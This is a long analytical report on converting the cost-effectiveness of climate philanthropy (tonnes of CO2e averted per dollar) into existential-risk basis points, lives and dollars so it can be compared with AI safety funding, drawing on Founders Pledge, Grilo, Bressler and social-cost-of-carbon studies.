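# Converting climate and AI safety cost-effectiveness into common units

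## What the two measures mean and what a conversion needs

Cost-effectiveness analysis in philanthropy estimates how much a donated dollar achieves. Analysts usually work within one field and use a unit that suits it. Climate funders count tonnes of greenhouse gas kept out of the atmosphere. AI safety is research and policy work meant to stop AI systems from causing catastrophes, and some of its funders count reductions in existential risk, which is the probability of human extinction or of another permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. Converting between the two units means working out how many tonnes of avoided emissions do as much good as a given cut in that probability. Several people have tried this since 2019, most of them in or near effective altruism, a movement that tries to steer money and careers to where they do the most good.

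Suppose a donor with $100,000 is choosing between two funds. One is Founders Pledge's Climate Fund, which has granted $75.9 million so far, much of it to groups that press governments for better clean-energy policy. The other is the Transformative AI Fund, which EA Funds launched in 2026 to support technical AI safety research and AI governance. That fund replaces the Long-Term Future Fund, which had made more than 820 grants since 2017.

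The funds' headline numbers do not settle the choice, because someone still has to estimate what they mean in tonnes or risk. Founders Pledge's *Reducing climate damage* lists $55 million contributed, $38.8 million granted and 1,485 donors for 2025. EA Funds plans quarterly reports on what it pays for and why. Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund*, a private fund in the same field, reports supporting 18 organisations in its first nine months.

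### The units

In this report, a tonne means one metric tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent (CO2e), which counts greenhouse gases by their warming effect relative to carbon dioxide. Academic papers often use tonnes of carbon instead, and burning one tonne of carbon produces about 3.7 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Cost per tonne is the dollars donated divided by the tonnes they are expected to avert.

A basis point is a term from finance for 0.01 percentage points, or one chance in 10,000. It measures an absolute reduction in risk, so removing one basis point from a 10% existential risk leaves 9.99%. Cutting a risk by a tenth removes 100 basis points if the risk was 10%, but only one if it was 0.1%. A smaller unit, the microdoom, is one chance in a million, so 100 microdooms make a basis point. Any figure in these units also needs a stated time period, because reducing this century's risk by one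 basis point is different from reducing the risk for all time by one basis point.

Cost per basis point is the number of dollars needed to lower existential risk by one basis point. Its inverse, basis points per billion dollars, gives the same information for a single estimate. For example, $100 million per basis point is 10 basis points per billion dollars.

Nearly all these numbers are expected values, which analysts calculate by multiplying each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. A project with a one-in-a-thousand chance of cutting existential risk by ten percentage points has an expected value of one basis point, although it will most likely achieve nothing.

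When cost is uncertain, inverting the mean cost per basis point does not give the mean number of basis points per dollar. If a project is equally likely to cost $1 million or $100 million per basis point, its mean cost is $50.5 million per basis point. But $100 million spent on it buys either 100 basis points or one, an average of 50.5, which works out to about $2 million each. A donor with a fixed sum to spend wants the mean of basis points per dollar. Sempere (2026), in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, simulated the cost of technical AI safety research and got a mean of about $94 billion per basis point. In the same simulation, the mean of basis points per dollar inverts to about $7 million per basis point. The difference comes from a few simulated cases in which the research does almost nothing.

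Marginal and average figures differ too. An average divides the whole effect by all the dollars, tonnes or people behind it, while a marginal figure gives the effect of adding one more. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* gives an average in one model, where 350 people together cut the risk by ten percentage points, or 286 microdooms each. It gives a marginal figure in another, which assumes that returns shrink as the field grows and that 100,000 people would cut the risk by twenty points. In that model, the next person to join averts 49 microdooms. Our donor is adding money to funds that already have some, and so needs marginal figures for both climate and AI safety.

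### The chain from dollars to risk

The most direct conversion turns the climate donation into basis points:

basis points per dollar = (tonnes per dollar) × (basis points per tonne)

The conversion needs an extra factor, the risk per tonne, which is the existential risk that one more tonne of emissions adds. Multiplying tonnes per dollar by this factor gives basis points per dollar, the unit already used for AI safety estimates.

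Grilo (2022), in *Longterm cost-effectiveness of Founders Pledge's Climate Change Fund*, did this calculation with a mean of 2,340 tonnes averted per dollar and 0.273 basis points per trillion tonnes, which gives 0.64 basis points per billion dollars. The result is the product of the two inputs, so an error in either changes it by the same factor. Grilo thought the first input was too optimistic. At one tonne per dollar, which he thought was closer to the standard Founders Pledge applies, the result is 0.00027 basis points per billion dollars.

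The chain also gives an exchange rate of about 3.7 trillion tonnes per basis point, using Grilo's risk per tonne. Grilo calculated that risk by dividing his estimate of the whole existential risk from climate change, one basis point, by the emissions he expected worldwide between 2020 and 2100, so one basis point corresponds to roughly all of those emissions. To match the AI safety fund, a climate charity has to avert about 3,700 tonnes per dollar for every basis point the fund removes per billion dollars.

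Multiplying two averages is accurate only if the links are independent, and here they may not be. In Founders Pledge's *Climate Fund Impact Report 2025*, the fund's manager, Johannes Ackva, describes a preference for projects that do best in the scenarios where the world most needs progress. If warming is also most dangerous in those scenarios, the tonnes these projects avert would have added more risk than the average tonne. Grilo assumed that the cost estimate he used, a personal guess from Ackva, already accounted for this.

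The chain leaves out every harm short of existential catastrophe, including heat deaths, lost harvests, and any ordinary damage from AI that a safety grant prevents.

### The route through lives or money

The alternative is to convert both tonnes and basis points into something else that people value. Ordinary harms then count, but each measure needs a separate conversion factor.

If lives are the common unit, the climate conversion requires the mortality cost of carbon, which is the expected number of deaths from emitting one more tonne. The AI conversion requires the number of lives that an existential catastrophe would cut short or prevent. If the catastrophe is extinction and only the eight billion people now alive count, a basis point of risk is worth 800,000 lives. Grilo also considered a future with ten billion people alive at a time for ten billion years, each living to 100. That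 future contains 10^18 lives, so a basis point is worth a hundred trillion lives, about 125 million times as many.

Life-years work in the same way and also account for the age at which people die. Rethink Priorities (2026), a research organisation, uses them in a fund that splits donations across causes. Its model scores global health funds in years of life saved, years of disability averted and doublings of someone's income for a year. It scores animal welfare funds in years of suffering avoided, and funds that work on AI, nuclear weapons or pandemics in expected years of human life saved. Moral weights then convert all of these to one scale, on which a year of human life counts as 1. The user also has to choose a risk profile, which is the rule that turns a spread of possible outcomes into one score, and how much to discount benefits in each of six time periods, the last of which starts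 500 years from now. Given those choices, the model already provides the AI half of our donor's comparison in life-years. It covered no climate funds when the fund launched in May 2026, though Rethink Priorities was close to finishing a comparison of climate with global health work.

If money is the common unit, the climate side needs the social cost of carbon, which is the value in today's money of all modelled damage from one more tonne of emissions. The AI side needs a money value for reducing the risk of death. Economists usually take this from the value of a statistical life, which scales up what people or governments will pay for small cuts in that risk. The economist Charles Jones uses $10 million, the figure the US government generally uses. He reasons that avoiding a 1% chance of one death is worth 1% of that, or $100,000, which is more than the country's annual output per head of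 about $86,000 (Stanford GSB, 2026). By the same arithmetic, cutting the risk by one basis point (0.01 percentage points) is worth $1,000 to each person protected. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on AI risk is justified in most of the scenarios he models, even with no value placed on future generations. A money comparison also raises the question of whether a dollar lost by a poor farmer should count for more than a dollar lost by a rich investor, an adjustment economists call equity weighting.

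One argument for staying with units of risk is that people can compare projects without settling the size of the future. A commenter on the microdoom calculation pointed out that people who expect 10^20 future lives and people who expect 10^40 can still agree on how many microdooms a project averts. Another reader replied that they may still disagree about how much of the total risk the project removes. A cut in this decade's risk removes much of the total if the dangerous period is short, but not if it lasts for millennia. Comparing projects in units of risk also assumes that a climate catastrophe and an AI catastrophe would destroy equally valuable futures. If civilisation could recover from one and not the other, a basis point of each risk is worth a different amount.

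### What anyone can observe

The two units rest on very different evidence. A coal plant's emissions can be calculated from how much coal it burns and how much carbon the coal contains. Averted tonnes are harder to estimate because they are the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the grant. The policy advocacy that Founders Pledge supports works through a long chain of steps in which a grant fills a funding gap, a charity campaigns, a policy changes, conditions in one country shift, and the shift spreads abroad. Founders Pledge lists hostile politics and later repeal among the things that can break this chain. Still, there are records of some steps, including whether a bill passed, whether power stations closed, and how much a country emitted.

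A basis point of existential risk leaves no such record, because it is a change in a subjective probability, a degree of belief about an event that happens once or never. Sempere calls randomised trials impossible here, since nobody can create several copies of the world and try a different safety programme in each. Even if someone could, distinguishing a 10% risk from a 9.99% risk by the usual statistical standards would take about 140 million worlds in each group. A century without a catastrophe would barely help distinguish the two figures either, because it is almost equally likely under both.

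Researchers can study intermediate results instead. Sempere suggests comparing the later careers of people who just made it into a safety fellowship with those of people who just missed. This could show whether the fellowship produces more researchers, but not how much an extra researcher lowers the probability of catastrophe. For that step, he sees no alternative to subjective estimates, which may not convince others or, sometimes, even the person who made them.

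### Three meanings of "dollars per basis point"

People also use "dollars per basis point" for three different quantities, and Sempere suspects that mixing them up has inflated the apparent value of work on existential risk.

One figure is the value of the reduction, which is the number of lives at stake multiplied by the value of a life. Jones's $1,000 per person is an example, as is any total based on the $50,000 to $100,000 or more that Sempere suggests for a year of life.

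Another is the most a donor should pay, given what else the money could do. If the alternative is a health charity that saves a life for about $5,000, then a basis point that saves 800,000 people is worth up to $4 billion. If the alternative is another project against existential risk, the limit drops to that project's cost per basis point. Funders call this limit a funding bar.

The last is the price, meaning what it costs to buy a basis point from the best project that still needs money.

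Sempere uses headphones as an example. He once estimated that good headphones gave him between $6,000 and $100,000 of value in productivity and mental health, and he is fairly sure he would pay $6,000 if he had no other option. But excellent headphones cost less than $500, so paying $6,000 would be foolish however much he values them. Similarly, a basis point may be worth billions, but a donor who pays billions for one wastes money if another project could provide it for millions.

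The published figures are easy to confuse because they all look like prices. A much-quoted figure of $20 billion per basis point comes from Open Philanthropy, the large funder now called Coefficient Giving. Sempere reads it as the cost at which work on existential risk would still beat global health spending, which makes it a funding bar set against an outside alternative. His own figure of $5.4 million is a far stricter bar, roughly what the field could pay per basis point if it spent all its money and eliminated existential risk.

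The result of Grilo's comparison depends heavily on which funding bar is used. He compared the climate fund's 0.64 basis points per billion dollars with six bars he had collected from funders and commentators. The fund cleared only the lowest, Open Philanthropy's $20 billion per basis point, which equals 0.05 basis points per billion. It fell short of the median bar, 2.17, by a factor of about three. All six bars are claims about what somebody should be willing to pay, but a donor choosing between two actual funds needs to know how many basis points the next $100,000 would buy from the climate fund and how many from the AI safety fund.

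## How many tonnes a donated dollar averts

The calculation for the climate fund starts with tonnes averted per dollar. Published costs per tonne range from a few cents to hundreds of dollars, mostly because the money pays for different things.

Some donations pay for cutting emissions directly, for example by insulating houses. In 2018 the economists Kenneth Gillingham and James Stock collected estimates of what such cuts cost under various American policies. A few policies saved more money than they cost, while others, including subsidies for electric cars, cost hundreds of dollars per tonne. Such figures can understate the value of supporting a young technology. Ackva, Phelan and colleagues (2023) point out that early solar subsidies looked like one of the most expensive ways to cut emissions, but helped make panels cheap everywhere. These researchers expect more than 95% of the resulting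 cuts to happen outside Germany, the country they credit most for the fall in price.

Other donations fund advocacy to change what governments fund and require. *Robust to Risk* (Ackva, Yang and colleagues, 2025) estimates that society spends about 200 times as much on climate as philanthropy does, so a charity that improves even a small fraction of that spending can avert many tonnes on a small budget. Founders Pledge argues that carbon offsets, which pay for direct cuts, could match the best advocacy only if there were almost no room to improve how governments spend. This is a good reason to expect some advocacy to be very cheap per tonne, but it doesn't show which charities' advocacy is.

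### Building an advocacy estimate

The best-known example concerns the Clean Air Task Force (CATF), an American advocacy group. It campaigned for the 2018 reform of 45Q, a US tax credit for companies that capture carbon dioxide instead of releasing it. Founders Pledge's *A guide to the changing landscape of high-impact climate philanthropy*, published in 2021, estimates what the campaign achieved. The calculation has this form:

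cost per tonne = campaign budget ÷ (chance the charity was needed × chance the policy works × tonnes per year × years brought forward)

The campaign cost about $4 million. Founders Pledge assumed a 95% chance that other groups would have secured the reform without CATF, and that if CATF was needed, the reform would otherwise have come two years later. It also assumed a 50% chance that the credit does nothing for carbon capture. These assumptions gave a cost of $1.63 per tonne averted in the United States, which implies that the credit averts about 49 million tonnes a year if it works, and that the campaign averted about 2.45 million tonnes in expectation.

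Founders Pledge chose these inputs to be pessimistic about CATF's impact. One person it consulted for an earlier report thought the bill would probably not have existed without the group. Raising the chance that CATF was needed from 5% to 50% would cut the cost to $0.16.

The much-quoted figure of $0.11 per tonne also includes an effect on the rest of the world. Technologies tend to get cheaper as companies build more of them, and Founders Pledge assumed that the cost of carbon capture falls by 10% each time capacity doubles. On that assumption, the plants built because of the credit could halve the cost by 2030. Founders Pledge then assumed that the lower cost would increase worldwide use of carbon capture by an amount equal to a tenth of its average use in scenarios that limit warming to 1.5°C.

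That last assumption matters more than the learning rate. At a rate of 8%, which Founders Pledge planned to use in its next version, the same construction would still cut costs by about 42%. But the global figure is 15 times cheaper than the American one because of the extra use worldwide, and Founders Pledge simply assumed how large that extra use would be.

The estimate is also based on a campaign that won, whereas a donor today has to fund campaigns that may lose. Founders Pledge allowed for this by assuming that CATF's average project is ten times less cost-effective, at about $1 per tonne. A donation also averts less if somebody else would have paid. Ackva and his co-authors suggested in 2023 that the chance of a climate grant being additional in this sense might be 20% or 60%, and that it is often hard to say which. The 45Q calculation leaves this chance out, and including it would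 raise the cost from $1 per tonne to between $1.70 and $5.

### Could the credit raise emissions?

In Founders Pledge's worst case, the credit has no effect. Critics, including Jeremy Fisher of the Sierra Club, an American environmental group, argue that it could do harm by keeping open coal plants that would otherwise close.

A coal plant emits roughly one kilogram of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour. If it captures 80% of that and receives a tax credit of $85 per tonne, the level CATF was seeking by early 2022, it earns 6.8 cents per kilowatt-hour from the credit. That could be enough to keep some old plants running. The Coal Creek plant in North Dakota was due to close and be replaced by wind power until a new developer planned to keep it open, calling the tax credits essential. Even if capture worked as designed, the plant would still emit a fifth of its carbon dioxide, while wind turbines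 emit almost none when running. Companies also sell much of the captured gas to oil producers, who pump it underground to force out more oil.

Defenders of the credit reply that capture has such a poor record at coal plants that it will keep few of them open. They value the credit for developing capture in industries such as cement and chemicals, which have fewer alternatives. This reasonably answers the worry about coal, but it weakens the case for $0.11 per tonne, because the study behind that estimate covered power plants. If few of them install capture, there is less construction to bring the cost down.

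A small chance of harm would not change the estimate much, but a larger one would. If the credit has a 50% chance of working, a 25% chance of doing nothing and a 25% chance of adding as many tonnes as success would avert, the expected tonnes averted halve and the cost per tonne doubles to $0.22. If harm is as likely as success and equally large, the expected tonnes averted fall to zero and the cost per tonne is undefined.

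### The range for climate funds

Rethink Priorities' *Can Climate Change Be More Cost-Effective than the Best GHD Interventions* (GHD stands for global health and development) uses a cost of $0.50 to $3.50 per tonne averted for "hits-based" climate funds, with a median of about $2. These funds expect most grants to fail and a few to succeed enormously. At $2 per tonne, our donor's $100,000 averts 50,000 tonnes, and the full range is about 29,000 to 200,000 tonnes. In the same comparison, safer climate giving, such as investing directly in carbon capture, was orders of magnitude less cost-effective than the best health charities.

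The range is probably too narrow. Its top is only seven times its bottom, while a single input to the 45Q estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten. Rethink Priorities based the range on funds such as Giving Green and Founders Pledge, so it isn't an independent check on them. Still, it is far more conservative than Grilo's mean of 2,340 tonnes per dollar, which came from a very wide cost interval and is nearly 5,000 times what $2 per tonne implies.

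### Whose dollars count

The $4 million in the 45Q estimate is the campaign's budget. It leaves out the tax revenue the government gives up and anything companies spend on capture beyond the credit. If the credit costs taxpayers $50 per tonne, for example, the 2.45 million tonnes behind the $1.63 figure cost them about $120 million, or thirty times the campaign's budget. The campaign and the credit together would then cost about $52 per tonne, which is no longer remarkably cheap compared with direct abatement.

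Whether the donor should count that money depends on what would otherwise have happened to it. If the government would have spent it on climate projects that achieve less, redirecting it costs taxpayers nothing extra. If it would have paid for hospitals or lower taxes, a full comparison should include the loss of those benefits. But a tax dollar need not count as much as a donated one, since the donor could have given theirs to an unusually effective charity.

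Costs per tonne from the same organisation can differ in what they count as the cost. The 45Q estimate divides advocacy dollars by tonnes. The innovation model that Ackva and colleagues described in 2023 instead uses the government money that advocacy brings in, and excludes the full cost of the technology.

Large public budgets also make grants look more powerful than they may be. Founders Pledge's *Why We’re Deploying $3M+ into European Climate Policy* (2026) describes a €500,000 grant to Cleantech for Europe, an industry group, to press for reform of the EU Innovation Fund. That fund has roughly €40 billion to deploy by 2034 but has paid out less than 3% of the money it has awarded. The fund is about 80,000 times the size of the grant, but the grant's effect depends on how likely reform is and how much it would improve the spending. A 1% chance of making the fund 1% more effective is worth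 €4 million of public money, or eight times the grant.

The AI safety figures in the previous section also mostly leave out other people's costs. Sempere's $5.4 million bar and the microdoom calculation include only the field's own money and people. They leave out what an AI company loses by delaying a model or spends complying with a law that a grant helped to pass. Jones, however, asks how much society should spend. So our donor can compare a charity's cost per tonne with a safety group's cost per basis point on roughly equal terms, as long as neither figure comes from a study of costs to society. The omitted costs may differ greatly between the two, and a donor who cares about them would have to estimate them for both funds.

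### Why Founders Pledge ranks grants instead

Founders Pledge published its 45Q figures to illustrate its reasoning, and called them "clearly wrong" at the time. By 2023, it had concluded that building up a cost per tonne from separate guesses was "fundamentally insufficient" to show that a climate grant has high impact. Analysts have too much freedom in choosing the model and its inputs, and they may overlook whether another group would have done the same work or another policy would have cut the same emissions. Founders Pledge thinks that in a field as crowded as climate, studying how well a project works is less than half the job.

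Ackva and colleagues roughly estimate the uncertainty as a factor of three for whether the funding is additional, and at least ten each for whether advocacy changes policy, how well the policy works at home, and how far its effects spread abroad. Multiplied together, these make a factor of at least 3,000.

The factor of 3,000 is the gap between all four steps going as well as possible and all four going as badly as possible. If the steps are independent, they will rarely all go the same way. Assuming also that each factor is the width of a 90% range, with a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the combined 90% range spans a factor of about 60. Ackva and his co-authors think some of their factors are too small, so the true range may well be wider than that, but 3,000 overstates the range their own inputs imply.

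Ackva and his co-authors address this by comparing grants with each other. Two charities that both lobby for new technology share many of the same unknowns, such as how often lobbying works, and a shared unknown raises or lowers both scores together. In an invented example, they compare a group promoting carbon removal in Europe with one promoting advanced geothermal energy in the United States. They score both on seven attributes, including the technology, the region, the strength of the organisation and how useful the work would be if mainstream climate solutions failed. The model multiplies the scores and repeats the calculation many times with different draws from the uncertain inputs. The geothermal group averages 123 and the carbon removal group 3.7. They round the ratio to 40, although the two averages give about 33. The geothermal group scores higher in 91% of the simulations.

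This is a sensible way to choose between climate grants, though the ranking depends on the scores. It is much less useful to a donor choosing between climate and AI safety, because a score of 123 has no unit and the donor needs a number of tonnes to convert into basis points. Some unknowns may cancel, since both funds support policy work and the success rate of lobbying affects both. The effect of a tax credit on emissions has no counterpart on the AI side, so that uncertainty does not cancel.

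### Political risk

The 45Q estimate assumes that a policy stays in force once it passes, but repeal shortens the period over which a policy averts emissions. Founders Pledge estimates that in 2025 the United States repealed about half of its climate policy and funding, including most of the tax credits for wind, solar and electric vehicles. The remaining policy was still stronger than the policy in place in early 2021. Founders Pledge's *Climate Fund Impact Report* (2025) adds that doubts about a policy's future can weaken it before any repeal, because companies may not invest if they expect to lose a subsidy.

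The fund changed its grants in response, continuing a shift it had begun in late 2023 from supporting single technologies to defending climate policy more broadly. In 2025 it committed $22.8 million, more than half of the year's grants, through DEPLOY/US, an organisation that builds up right-of-centre groups working on climate and clean energy. The aim is for climate policy to survive changes of government. Estimating the cost per tonne of this work is even harder than for 45Q, because the benefit depends on which policies would otherwise be lost, perhaps years from now.

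Ackva and colleagues also recommend "robust diversification", which means choosing grants that are unlikely to fail together and favouring those that work when climate politics goes badly. How well this works depends on how closely the risks in different regions are linked. *Robust to Risk* warns that splitting money evenly between the United States and Europe does little to spread risk when both face the same political setbacks. The impact report describes Europe's political risks as "(somewhat)" independent of American ones, which makes the case for European grants look stronger.

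The 2026 war between the United States and Iran, and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, changed the estimates again. In *Iran and the Energy Crisis* (2026), Founders Pledge expects the energy shock to speed up the move away from fossil fuels overall, but that doesn't make every climate grant more valuable. For example, it doubts that donors could do much to speed up China's exports of solar panels, batteries and electric cars, because these were already surging. It looks for "pivotal" decisions that could go either way, and sees many of them in Europe, where the crisis has increased the chances of both a backlash against climate policy and a stronger push for clean energy. According to Founders Pledge's *$178M Over Six Years* (2026), the fund used a new impact model to help estimate how much of its money to move there.

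About $2.2 million of the new European money, part of it from a co-funder, goes to defending the EU's carbon market. Founders Pledge usually avoids such politicised fights, which are less likely to succeed, but made an exception because cleaner steel, cement and other heavy industry in Europe depend on the carbon price. The announcement gives no cost per tonne for these grants.

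## What a tonne costs in deaths and lost income

At $2 per tonne, our donor's $100,000 averts 50,000 tonnes. To compare this with a donation outside climate work, the donor needs to know the harm those tonnes would have done, measured either in deaths (the mortality cost of carbon) or in money (the social cost of carbon). Neither measure is designed to include the chance that warming ends civilisation, which needs separate estimates.

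### Deaths per tonne

Bressler (2021), in *The mortality cost of carbon*, estimated that a tonne emitted in 2020 causes 0.000226 deaths (2.26 × 10^-4) by 2100. That is one death for every 4,434 tonnes, about what 3.5 average Americans emit in their lifetimes. The calculation has this form:

deaths per tonne = sum over all years of (warming caused by the tonne × proportional rise in the death rate per degree × deaths expected that year anyway)

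Bressler estimated how much warming raises the death rate by surveying 100 studies and fitting a curve to the three that best met his criteria. The curve gives about 100,000 extra deaths a year while warming stays below 2°C, and more than four million a year at 4°C. Because the curve steepens as temperatures rise, a tonne emitted in 2020 does most of its harm late in the century. A million tonnes emitted that year cause about five deaths between 2046 and 2050, and 40 between 2096 and 2100.

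The result therefore depends heavily on how hot the world gets. The main estimate assumes 4.1°C of warming by 2100. If countries hold warming to 2.4°C, a tonne causes 0.000107 deaths, less than half as many. The hotter scenario now looks too pessimistic for a central estimate. *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* (Rennert, Errickson and colleagues, 2022) used projections in which median emissions fall to roughly 40% of current levels by 2100. At $2 per tonne, saving a life costs about $8,900 in the hotter scenario, so our donor saves about eleven lives. In the cooler scenario, it costs about $18,700, so the donor saves about five.

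Bressler's estimates range from −0.000171 to 0.000678 deaths per tonne, so even the sign is uncertain. The low estimate would mean that a tonne prevents deaths, which could happen if milder winters save more people than hotter summers kill. The high estimate is three times the central one.

The count also leaves out deaths from infectious disease, war, hunger and floods, and from air pollution caused by burning fossil fuels. Bressler thinks these omissions probably make his figure too low. The count also stops in 2100, although much of the carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries.

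The estimated cost of saving a life can change a lot depending on how many years of deaths are counted. In 2016 Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity, estimated that Cool Earth, a rainforest charity, saved a life for about $97,300. According to the 2019 *Review of Climate Cost-Effectiveness Analyses*, that estimate included only the deaths that avoiding a tonne of emissions prevents in a single year. Counting 50 years of deaths and correcting some other errors lowered the cost to about $5,900.

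### From damage to dollars

Economists usually calculate the social cost of carbon using a model with four modules. The economic module projects population and output, and uses them to project emissions. The climate module estimates the resulting temperatures and sea levels. The damage module puts a money value on the harm, and the discounting module converts future harm into its value today. The modeller runs the model twice, the second time with a small pulse of extra emissions. The difference in discounted damage, divided by the extra tonnes, is the social cost of carbon.

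Rennert and colleagues ran their GIVE model 10,000 times with randomly drawn values for the uncertain inputs. The mean was $185 per tonne, and 90% of the results fell between $44 and $413. Deaths from changing temperatures account for $90 of the mean and agriculture for $84. Sea-level rise adds only $2, partly because sea level responds slowly to warming and the researchers assume that coastal regions adapt well. At $185 per tonne, the donor's 50,000 tonnes would have done about $9 million of damage.

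That figure depends heavily on the discount rate. At 2% a year, $1,000 of damage 80 years from now counts as $205 today, and at 3% it counts as $94. GIVE's mean is $308 per tonne at a near-term rate of 1.5%, but $80 at 3%. The 2016 version of DICE, William Nordhaus's older model, gave $44. Lowering the rate from 3% to 2% accounts for about three-quarters of the increase from $44 to $185. Rennert and colleagues chose 2% because interest rates had fallen and the rate matched a survey of economists. Whether harm to future people should count for less is an ethical question, and a donor who uses a published social cost of carbon adopts the answer implied by its discount rate.

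The estimated damage per tonne also depends on the value placed on a life. When Bressler added his estimate of deaths to DICE, the social cost of carbon rose from $37 to $258 per tonne. He valued a year of life at four times the world's average consumption per person, or nearly $48,000, wherever the person lived. Using one times average consumption gives $135, and using sixteen times gives $789. The Climate Impact Lab, a research group whose work he used, put the damage from deaths alone at $38 per tonne when it valued life-years according to each region's income, and at $149 when it gave every death the same value.

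### How far the estimates spread

Other models give results well outside GIVE's range. *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon* uses the 2023 version of DICE and reports $66 per tonne, or $50 if the world follows the model's optimal policy. *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change* (Bilal and Känzig, 2024) reports more than $1,200.

Moore, Drupp and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesis of evidence yields high social cost of carbon*, collected 1,823 estimates from 147 studies. The median was $39, but a few extremely high estimates raised the mean to $132. They then surveyed researchers who had written those studies, who thought the published estimates were too low overall. Reweighting the estimates towards the model features and discount rates that these researchers preferred gave a mean of $283, with a 90% range of $32 to $874. The reweighted mean relies on the judgement of people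 who build such models, but it is probably a better guide than the raw average, which gives an old, simple model as much weight as a recent one.

One major disagreement is over what a hot year does to an economy. In most models, it lowers output for that year, and growth then continues at its usual rate. If warming also lowers the growth rate, the losses compound. Cutting annual growth from 2% to 1.9% leaves an economy about 5% smaller after 50 years than it would have been, and 9% smaller after 100. *Meta-emulation* (2025) counts only 579 estimates out of 14,152 that include a direct effect on growth. Moore and colleagues find that lasting damage to output raises the social cost of carbon by roughly 50%, other things being equal.

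Bilal and Känzig get their much higher figure by studying how economies respond to global temperature instead of each country's own. They argue that global temperature is more closely tied to extreme weather. The EDHEC Climate Institute thinks this method may capture losses that spread between countries, for example through supply chains, which local studies miss. But it hides differences between places, which matter to a donor who wants to give more weight to losses among the poor.

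Tipping points are thresholds beyond which a change in part of the climate system reinforces itself, as thawing permafrost may. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) explains that they raise the social cost of carbon because averting a tonne of emissions might prevent or delay the change. Once the change happens, that benefit disappears and the social cost of carbon drops, even though the damage lasts a long time. The size of the effect depends on which tipping points a model includes and whether one can trigger another. Nordhaus found that melting of the Greenland ice sheet, modelled alone, adds little to the social cost of carbon.

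### The official American figure

The United States government has largely stopped using these estimates. Federal agencies had used them since 2008 (Congressional Research Service, 2025, *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases*), and the value under President Biden was $190 per tonne (Chemnick, 2025, *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon*). In January 2025 President Trump disbanded the group that maintained the federal estimates. That May, the acting head of the White House's regulatory office told agencies in a memo that the occasions for putting a money value on emissions would be "few to none" because the uncertainties were too great (Clark, 2025, *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154, Entitled "Unleashing American Energy"*).

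The damage per tonne is uncertain, but a range of $32 to $874 doesn't justify a value of zero. Leaving the damage out of a cost-benefit calculation has the same effect as setting it to zero. In February 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) repealed its finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, along with its limits on vehicle emissions. It expected the repeal to add 8.3 billion tonnes of emissions by 2055. The Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* explains that the agency put no money value on the resulting climate damage. At $190 per tonne, and ignoring when the emissions happen, the damage would be about $1.6 trillion, compared with $920 billion for the agency's highest estimate of the repeal's net benefit.

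### Whose dollar is it?

The usual social cost of carbon adds up dollars lost by rich and poor people. Comparing it with a gift to a very poor household requires equity weighting. Economists commonly assume that a dollar is worth 1/k^η as much to someone with k times the income, where η (eta) sets how quickly extra money loses its value. For someone with ten times the income, a dollar is worth a tenth as much if η is 1 and a hundredth as much if η is 2.

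Hillebrandt (2019), in *Global development interventions are generally more effective than climate change interventions*, compared climate work with GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to very poor people. He added up a 2018 study's estimates of the damage from a tonne in each country to get $417. In the first version, he compared this total directly with the cost of averting a tonne and concluded that climate work generally did more good. That comparison would be right only if people as poor as GiveDirectly's recipients bore all the damage. Under that assumption, climate work that averts a tonne for $10 would be about 42 times as cost-effective as cash.

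After readers objected, Hillebrandt reversed his conclusion and changed the title. The new version treated the whole $417 as if Americans on a typical income had lost it. With η at 1.5, a dollar is worth 1,260 times as much to a GiveDirectly recipient as to one of those Americans, which gives:

$417 ÷ 1,260 = $0.33 of benefit per tonne

$0.33 ÷ $10 per tonne = 3% of the cost-effectiveness of cash

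He reported 0.42%, which is the same result divided again by 7.95. He took the median charity recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator, to be 7.95 times better than cash.

In November 2019 a critic argued that this calculation mixed up its units. The critic read the 2018 study as giving India's damage in dollars lost by Indians and America's in dollars lost by Americans, so each country's damage would need its own weight before being added to the total.

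Damage was about $85 per tonne in India and $48 in America. Dividing both by 1,260 gives 7 cents and 4 cents. The critic instead compared each country's average income with the $180 a year that a GiveDirectly recipient consumes. India's average income of roughly $2,000 is 11 times that, and 11 to the power of 1.5 is about 37. The damage in India is therefore equivalent to a recipient losing about $2.30, and the damage in America to less than a cent. The total for all countries is $5.67 per tonne, so if averting a tonne costs $10, climate work is 57% as cost-effective as giving cash.

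The same weighted harm is $36,834 per tonne when the unit is a dollar to an average American. An equity-weighted social cost of carbon is therefore hard to interpret unless its author specifies whose dollar is the unit.

The dispute is about whether the 2018 study had already converted each country's damage into American terms. Hillebrandt thought it had, and a commenter pointed out that economists conventionally use the United States as the reference country. If it had, the critic's weights would count the same poverty twice. The critic replied that the study describes adjustments for rising incomes within a country over time, but none for differences between countries today. India's damage figure also looks too low to include such an adjustment, since it is less than twice America's even though India has four times the population, a more vulnerable climate and much lower incomes. Hillebrandt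 emailed the researchers, who did not reply, and he called the matter ambiguous, but the critic's reading fits the evidence better.

Even the 57% figure depends on other inputs that are easy to dispute. If averting a tonne costs $2 instead of $10, climate work is 2.8 times as cost-effective as cash by the critic's method, but only about a third as cost-effective as the median GiveWell charity. Changing η matters as much. If η is 1, Hillebrandt's own method gives 35% instead of 3%, because the weight falls from 1,260 to 120.

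The $417 is also about ten times the official US figure of the time, because the 2018 study assumed that warming permanently damages GDP. One of Hillebrandt's readers objected that this compares an effect on growth with a one-off cash transfer. If cash transfers also help an economy grow, a fair comparison should count that growth too.

### Rethink Priorities' comparison with global health

In 2026 Rethink Priorities compared climate funds with the best opportunities in global health. It estimated that climate funds save a life for a median of about $10,000, counting only deaths from heat and fossil-fuel air pollution. The best health programmes save an adult for about $1,600 or a child under five for about $2,550. With $100,000, our donor would save about ten lives through a climate fund and 39 to 62 through the best health programmes.

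At $2 per tonne, a cost of $10,000 per life saved implies 0.0002 deaths per tonne. That is close to Bressler's main estimate, although Rethink Priorities includes deaths from air pollution and he does not. The number of air-pollution deaths averted per tonne also depends on how a grant reduces carbon dioxide. Closing a coal plant also cuts soot, but removing carbon dioxide from the air does not.

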